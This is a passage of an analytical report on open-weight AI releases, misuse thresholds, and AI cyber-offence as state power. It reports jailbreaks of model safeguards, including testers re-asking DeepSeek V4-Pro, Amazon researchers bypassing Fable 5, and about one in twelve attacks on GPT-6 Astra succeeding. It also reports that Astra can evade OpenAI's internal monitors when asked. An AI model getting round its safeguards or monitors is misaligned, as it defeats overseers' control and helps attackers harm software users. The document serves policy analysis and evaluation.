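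These figures are good evidence against a broad economic transformation but rather poor evidence about *P*, because decisive advantage would belong to one holder, and one company's gains barely change national averages. If a company that produces a thousandth of a country's output doubles its production with the same staff, the country's productivity rises by 0.1%, which an economist could easily mistake for noise.

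### Whether anyone is pulling ahead

Developers' internal models are a better place to look for a lead. Anthropic's August risk report describes one, Model 2, that the company did not plan to release. Mowshowitz thinks it was probably the best model in the world at the time. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, though, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's capabilities, since Anthropic may have built it for internal research and put little work into anything else.

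This lead was small, but outsiders know about it only because of the report, and it was largest in the area most likely to produce further leads. A company that wanted to gain an advantage quietly would probably do something similar on a larger scale.

Public comparisons don't show one developer far ahead of the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, and Anthropic and OpenAI both reported reaching or approaching a research threshold in November 2026. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't give it a lead if OpenAI is speeding up too. Neither company can override all its rivals while the other is level with it. But the two together may still have a large advantage over everyone else, and a tie between them doesn't protect a small country or a customer.

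None of this evidence shows that anyone has a decisive advantage. It also gives little assurance about next year, because such an advantage might appear late and suddenly. If AI does half of the work in a research project almost instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the project runs twice as fast. If the share that needs people then falls by ten percentage points a year, the speed-up grows to 2.5 times after one year, then to 3.3, 5 and 10 times over the next three. After five years, people are no longer a bottleneck, and only chips and the length of experiments limit the pace. Automation advances steadily in this example, but someone who checked after two years would see the project running 3.3 times as fast and might conclude that nothing dramatic was happening. The change would take even longer to show up in productivity statistics.

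### The interval so far

The first biological crossing came on May 22, 2025. The first plausible crossing of the AI research line came 544 days later, or just under 18 months, if we date it to November 17, 2026, when OpenAI rated a released model High for self-improvement. The gap is similar for OpenAI alone, whose first High rating in self-improvement came exactly 16 months after its first in biology.

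The length of the interval depends partly on how developers handle doubt. When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 was past the known-weapons line, it acted as if the model were. In April 2026 it had unusual doubts about whether Mythos Preview was past the research line, but concluded that it wasn't. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI doing the research. If Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as it treated Opus 4, the research line would have counted as crossed on April 7, 2026, and the interval would have been 320 days.

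OpenAI also kept GPT-6 Astra below High. The model solved 32 of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve, but this was below the company's threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High 75 days later. A slightly lower threshold could have brought the first High rating forward by months.

The research line is an early sign of *P* because faster research is one of the most likely ways to turn a small lead into a decisive one. It isn't *P* itself, because a company with a model at OpenAI's High level still needs its researchers and chips, and it must turn better models into money, weapons or influence before anyone catches up. *P* could also arrive through office work, which the research line doesn't track.

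*M* is May 2025 if the known-weapons line determines when open release stops. Open models would have reached that line in early October 2025 with a lag of 4.4 months, or in late November with a lag of six months. If every developer had obeyed the threshold, open models would have stopped there, about a year before the frontier reached the research line. By then, at a steady pace of progress, the gap between frontier and open models would have been about four times the ordinary gap for a 4.4-month lag, and the real pace has increased. If *P* had not arrived by December 5, 2026, *P − M* is at least 562 days.

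The order changes if a different biological line decides.

| Line that stops open release | When the frontier crossed it | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, when developers can't rule out significant help | May 2025 | Biology first, by just under 18 months |
| Known weapons, when a laboratory trial shows substantial help | Unknown; the mid-2025 trial did not show it | Unclear |
| Novel weapons, as Anthropic and OpenAI now define them | Not by November 2026 | AI research first |

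Supporters of open weights are therefore right about which line was crossed first under the rules Anthropic and OpenAI use, since both companies' safeguards for known weapons already rule out publishing. Their complaint is strongest for the first row, where models were withheld for a year and a half because of a danger that the best trial could not confirm. A rule based on novel weapons would have let open models keep pace with the frontier past the research line, unless a cyber threshold had stopped them first. It would also have meant publishing models that might help a novice with a known weapon, based on a trial too small to rule out a doubling of the novice's odds.

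## What happened to open releases after the biological line

Developers have released open models beyond the known-weapons line. As of December 2026, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best public closed model. If open releases had stopped at the line, the best open model would be slightly weaker than Claude Opus 4, which dates from May 2025. OpenAI published a model only after judging it to be below its thresholds, and Meta has kept its strongest model closed, partly for security. Chinese developers have kept publishing models close to the frontier.

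### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, the month it rated GPT-5 High in biology, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. Anyone could download and fine-tune them, so testing them unmodified would not have been enough. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

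They collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with other companies' open models and with closed ones.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training tools. This is a demanding test, since few attackers have tools as good, but it covers only the methods of August 2025.

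OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what other open models could already do. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would increase the biological capabilities of open models marginally at most. They write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

A comparison with other open models is a weak limit on its own, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points, the best open model is at 70, and each new release adds 3 points. The tenth release reaches 100, although none of the ten made much difference by itself. OpenAI also had the High threshold, which doesn't move when another developer releases a model.

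### What Meta opened and what it kept

Meta was still publishing the weights of its main models in early 2025. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) describes Meta's later course as closed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 and would not say whether it would publish the weights.

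On October 15 Meta published a large model, Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and is meant for desktop computers. It was the second open model in the series, after the much smaller Glimmer, according to AiSeek (2026). Meta told reporters that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. The February 2025 version of that framework forbade the release of any model rated High, so Meta presumably rated this one lower.

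Three days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, but did not release its weights. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons. These reasons are hard to interpret. "Security" may refer to misuse, but performance is not a reason based on misuse, and Meta has an obvious commercial reason to keep a model that competes with OpenAI's.

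Muse Spark Open was also far behind. It scored 5.1% when Amazon (2026) tested it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of realistic programming tasks, compared with 63.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon was promoting a competing model, but its choice of settings alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models tested.

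Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before the promised date. They published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and asked them to build working attacks. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

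In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It also beat GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at hacking in June, on both tests. K3 was much weaker than the closed models but clearly better than earlier open models for anyone who needed a model they could use without supervision.

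Moonshot still published the weights, along with a technical report and some of its infrastructure (The Decoder, 2026). The joint assessment couldn't have stopped the release, since neither government body has authority over what a Chinese company publishes.

The two institutes tested K3 only on hacking, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's first precautions concerned biology. CAISI did look at biology when it assessed GLM-5.2, and found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of American models. Like xAI's test with forbidden questions, this measures what the model refuses to answer, not what it knows.

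### A version with less hacking skill

Moonshot applied its own misuse limit to its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 24. Its staff had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as they trained it further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that they traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. They removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

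Moonshot then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The released version therefore failed twice as often, but it still outperformed K3 on these tasks.

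This is rare evidence from a large commercial model that hacking is hard to separate from programming. Filtering might achieve more than this result shows, because K3.1 Pro was made by further training K3 and could have retained whatever K3 had already learned.

Moonshot's reason is that it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Despite the word "absolute", this is a relative standard. A fixed threshold would keep open models just below *F(M)* permanently. If Moonshot treats three months as its rule, an open model may reach *F(t − 3)*, however dangerous that level becomes.

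Such a rule is good for open models as a counterweight, because it keeps them behind closed models without capping their capabilities. It is doubtful as protection against misuse, because the existence of a better closed model doesn't mean that attackers can use it freely. They have to get past its filters and may lose their accounts.

### DeepSeek and Amazon

DeepSeek published V4-Pro around April 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On a simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A network attack using 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about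 $85 with Opus 4.5.

The strongest American open model came from Amazon, which published Ergo on December 1, 2026. Amazon explains that customers wanted to run AI on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. On software tasks that Amazon kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 55.3% but behind GPT-6 Astra at 80.8%. GPT-5.5 is a successor to the first GPT-5, which OpenAI had rated High in biology. Programming scores are poor evidence about biology, but they show that the general ability of American open models has risen well past the point where OpenAI began taking precautions.

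### Three months behind or six

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag between open and closed models with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he finds the first day a public closed model scored at least as high. Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published that model's weights on November 4.

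The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and some 195 days behind when K3.1 Pro replaced it about 100 days later. An estimate made on the day of a release therefore understates how far behind open models usually are.

Other estimates use narrower tests or personal judgement. AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* gives his overall judgement of K3.

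| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, on December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | General | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

Part of the disagreement is about which model and which ability to measure, but the choice of test matters too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because every benchmark is a product of its era. On a test so old that every new model gets nearly full marks, open models will seem to have caught up. Mowshowitz thinks K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice, which would make its real lag longer than its scores imply. AISI's figures, however, may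 slightly overstate the lag, because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. The frontier includes unreleased models, so the true lag is longer. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a public lag of 93 days becomes a lag of about five months.

AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag in time has been shrinking. The gap in capability may still be growing. With the doubling times from the earlier example, an 8-month lag is a 2.5-fold gap if capability doubles every six months, while a 5.5-month lag is a 3.6-fold gap if it doubles every three months. Mowshowitz makes the same point about K3, writing that it is fewer months behind than earlier open models were, but that "the months are denser now".

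A single figure also hides large differences between kinds of work. Amazon's comparison includes both its own test runs and scores from independent leaderboards.

| Test | Best open model | Best closed model | Best closed model of the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Professional work (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 76.4 | 47.3 |
| Machine learning (FrontierML) | 29.6 | 57.5 | 16.9 |
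| Science (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| Very long software tasks (Amazon's own test) | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |

Open models have roughly caught up with closed ones on the programming and professional tests. On machine learning, science and very long tasks, the abilities that automated AI research needs, the best closed models score about two to three and a half times as high. A business with the necessary chips can get nearly the best performance on routine office work from an open model, but a rival can't use one to match Anthropic's research.

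### Which releases the thresholds stopped

Moonshot's unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a developer withholding a model because of misuse. Withholding it weakened the counterweight only slightly, because Moonshot published a model with nearly the same abilities.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models past the known-weapons line are a less clear case. The safeguards those models require rule out publishing the weights, but both companies earn money by selling access and would probably have kept their best models closed anyway. The thresholds seem to have been a second reason for keeping these models closed, after the commercial one. Muse Wonder probably belongs in the same group, although Meta's mention of security leaves some doubt.

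gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open came out because their developers judged them to be below a misuse threshold. Here the thresholds worked as intended, and the result was two open models well behind the frontier. Kimi K3 came out regardless of a government warning that its safeguards allowed offensive hacking, and DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 had safeguards that did little to hinder testers. Ergo is harder to place, because customer demand doesn't tell us whether Amazon applied a threshold first.

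The early-withholding argument therefore describes what would happen if every developer followed Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, not what has happened. If they had, open models would have been at least 560 days behind on December 3, 2026, but the best one was 93 days behind the public frontier. The argument's second premise, that developers withhold every model past a misuse threshold, holds for two companies that were unlikely to publish their best models anyway.

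The thresholds could have been respected more than this suggests. A programming score does not show whether K3.1 Pro would help a novice make a weapon, and a model could be near the frontier in general ability while knowing little about dangerous viruses. Someone would have to fine-tune K3.1 Pro for biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to find out whether it is past the line.

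## Cyber offence as misuse risk and as state power

A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software would help a gang hold hospitals to ransom and an intelligence agency read a rival government's files. Such a model becomes dangerous and powerful at the same time, whereas in biology or office work one might come long before the other. In the earlier scheme, a misuse date and at least part of *P* fall on the same day, so moving the threshold can't separate them. A developer that withholds the model to stop criminals also keeps a strategic tool for itself and perhaps for its government.

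### What a secret flaw is worth

A software flaw is most useful to an attacker while the software's maker doesn't know about it and so hasn't written a fix. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to repair it.

States want zero-days for espionage, sabotage and coercion. Spies can use them to stay inside a ministry's network unnoticed for years, and saboteurs can use them to break machinery. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, relied on several previously unknown flaws in Windows to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Coercion is harder because a state that proves it can switch off a rival's power grid may reveal the flaw it depends on, which the rival can then fix.

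Criminals want the same flaws, usually to make money quickly, and they sometimes get them from states. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later WannaCry, a program that used one of them, locked more than 200,000 computers worldwide and demanded payment, disrupting British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users hadn't installed it.

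### Whether to disclose or keep

A US agency that finds an unknown flaw in software can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep the flaw secret and exploit it. The government chooses through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The agency sends the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation, and other agencies have five working days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree. An interagency board then considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much intelligence it might yield. An agency that disagrees with the board's decision can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reviews every year the flaws it has kept secret.

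Outsiders can't tell how well this works. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can restrict what the government discloses. Its first public figures include the 39 flaws it disclosed in 2023 but not the number it kept secret. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, so the Chinese government may know about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

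AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret, because other people become more likely to find them. Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws secret and outsiders find 5% of the remaining ones each year. After three years, about 86 are still secret. If AI models raise that rate to 50%, only 12 or 13 are. But an agency with its own strong model could find replacements much faster.

The American process also depends on flaws being scarce enough for a board to discuss individually. It applies only to flaws that government agencies find or acquire, so a company that finds thousands with its own model decides for itself what to do with them. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner.

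### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it for defence, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

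Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card that its safety framework, which has no cyber threshold, did not require any of this. One of the most prominent cases of a company withholding a model because of misuse was therefore decided outside the company's published rules.

Access widened fairly quickly. After several weeks of work with the US government, the security industry and its partners, Anthropic added about 150 organisations on June 2 (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Since October, security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

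Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and assessed exploiting known flaws separately from finding new ones. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

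The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Compared with the 2025 level, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May, but they had also started spending far more on looking for them. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage at this task was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

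Defenders mostly need to find flaws, which public models could already do fairly well. Attackers also need to exploit them, and Mythos Preview was far better at this than public models. Keeping the model private therefore probably denied more to attackers than to the defenders left out of Glasswing, which strengthens the case for withholding it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the December tests

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

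By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Irregular, an outside evaluator, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

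OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from September 3. Selected organisations got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on safeguards to limit misuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to, so monitoring may catch less than it did with earlier models.

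AISI has since run the hardest public test of such models, on a simulated network called Zero Energy. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had found a significant improvement on simulated attacks, and Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one against a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported the results on December 1, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

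| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% on this network, at the 95% confidence level. They are weaker evidence about other networks. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

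The cost may matter more than the success rate. A large intelligence agency could already pay skilled people to break into a company. At $168 an attempt, a petty criminal or a very poor state could also afford to try if they had the model without its safeguards, and publishing the weights would give them that.

### Nineteen days of export controls

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners on its own staff (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department had used export controls, which earlier officials had applied to encryption software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American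 use of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

The letter cited national security without giving details. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* claimed that this gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details and had only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

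Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account of the evidence. It reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one. If this is right, the order did little to keep the ability shown in the report away from foreigners, who could already get it from a Chinese developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and said a political motive was hard to rule out.

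On June 26 the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

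The government came out of the dispute with more access than before. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff, significant computing power for government research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It would also take part in a clearing house that President Trump had ordered on June 2, which Just Security describes as a voluntary arrangement for finding and repairing software flaws.

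These commitments are about testing and defence. But an agency that tests a model's hacking ability learns what the model can do before rivals can use it, and a clearing house may learn of flaws before anyone has fixed them. The public cannot check whether this knowledge reaches the agencies that attack foreign networks.

OpenAI also limited its next release at the government's request, showing GPT-5.6 first to partners that the government had approved. In August the administration reportedly finalised a framework for such cases and kept it secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It does not cover open models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)), so the government has less control over these models, which nobody can recall after release, than over closed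 models, whose developers can still filter requests and close accounts.

### Whether defenders get enough time

Anthropic's main argument for withholding is that it lets defenders fix their software before attackers have similar models. The best test of this argument is how many flaws defenders fix. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a few weeks. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version.

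Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 62% were real and serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be. Anthropic had told the maintainers about 530 serious flaws by May 22, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

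Even if all 75 fixes came in the 45 days after the launch, repairing 3,900 flaws at that pace would take more than six years. That overstates the likely time, since many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But Anthropic's average repair time of two weeks seems too low, because it presumably leaves out the flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

How much time defenders have depends on how far open models lag behind. From cyber tests, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. Counted from April 7, that would mean open models catch up between early August and early November. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models follow the trend, they should match it between March and June 2027, which gives defenders 11 to 14 months. The maintainers would have to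 work about seven times as fast as they did at first to fix 3,900 flaws in 11 months.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Defenders outside Glasswing could still do a lot without the best model, so withholding it harmed them less than it might seem. But this also weakens the case for withholding, because it suggests that the shortage is of people to check and install fixes, which exclusive access to a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't relieve.

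The number of attacks is a rougher test. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. This was consistent with defenders using their time well. In November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, which it blamed on attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

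Those attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses, so the attackers didn't need anything like Mythos Preview. Withholding a frontier model does nothing to prevent such attacks, and the few extra months it gives defenders don't help an organisation that neglects basic security.

### Whether one firm or one state stays ahead

Critics of withholding reply that the time gained also benefits whoever holds the model. For a single company, that advantage has been short. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*), although Epoch AI thinks it was well behind Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Mythos 5 in one of these simulations, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Anthropic's clear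 lead over its main rival, OpenAI, therefore lasted three or four months.

The programme's partners may have gained a more lasting advantage. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and for two months they had a tool that most of their competitors lacked. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. The later expansions weaken this objection, but smaller firms still got access last.

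The case is stronger for a state. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and in July the best open Chinese model was far behind their models at exploiting flaws. The June order applied equally to British and Chinese citizens, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. The government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how allies such as Britain test these models and try them in their own defences, but in June their access to the strongest ones depended on the US government. Anthropic had said in April that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", so an advantage for one group of states was part of its reasoning.

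Other states may also have such tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous attacks against several government organisations in another Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the United States to build "cyber overmatch", so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American limits could help Chinese companies by slowing US developers and pushing foreign customers towards their Chinese rivals.

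Whether a state's advantage lasts depends largely on how fast people fix the flaws, which also decides whether withholding protects anyone. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open after *L* months is

*share open = 2^(−L/h)*

| Time to fix half of the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | Under 1% |
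| 3 months | 40% | 8% |
| 12 months | 79% | 53% |

If software flaws are fixed quickly, criminals find few left to exploit when an equally good open model arrives, but the state that had the model first has also lost most of the flaws it could use. If they are fixed slowly, the delay protects few people and the leading state keeps most of what it found. The delay therefore tends to either protect the public or preserve the leading state's advantage, rather than do both. The early open-source figures suggest that repair is slow.

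The formula leaves out two ways for a state to keep its advantage even when repair is fast. The state may use the model to find flaws and never report them, which leaves them open until somebody else finds them. It may also use a flaw to enter a network before the fix arrives. The fix closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder already inside, so a lead of a few months could give a state access for years.

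### How to tell which effect is larger

With Anthropic's help, AISI or a similar body could measure how much protection the delay provided. Whenever a strong open model appears, it could run the model on software in which Mythos Preview had found serious flaws and count how many of the unfixed ones the model finds. If the model finds few, because defenders have repaired most of the flaws or because it is still too weak, the delay was useful. If it finds hundreds, the delay mainly postponed the danger. The count should also include flaws with a fix that most users haven't installed, since WannaCry spread through one of these.

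Investigators could also compare the dates of real attacks. If criminals mostly exploit known weaknesses, as in the attacks the NCSC reported in November, withholding models has had little effect so far in either direction. If criminals start using flaws soon after an open model can find them, the months before its release were valuable.

A state's advantage is much harder to measure because the state has strong reasons to hide it. The US government could publish how many flaws it discloses each year, how many it keeps and for how long, and how many it found with models that nobody else could use. A large rise in kept flaws after April 2026 would be fairly strong evidence that withholding a model had given the government an offensive advantage as well as time for defence. Without those figures, the evidence will have to come from victims, who might discover in a few years that intruders entered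 their networks in mid-2026 through flaws that only a withheld model could readily have found. That would mean the advantage was larger than it appeared at the time.

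## Cryptography export controls in the 1990s

Throughout the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In public, officials talked mainly about criminals and terrorists, but the intelligence agencies also wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Enough documents are now public to compare the two motives, which nobody can yet do for decisions to withhold AI models.

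### Encryption on the munitions list

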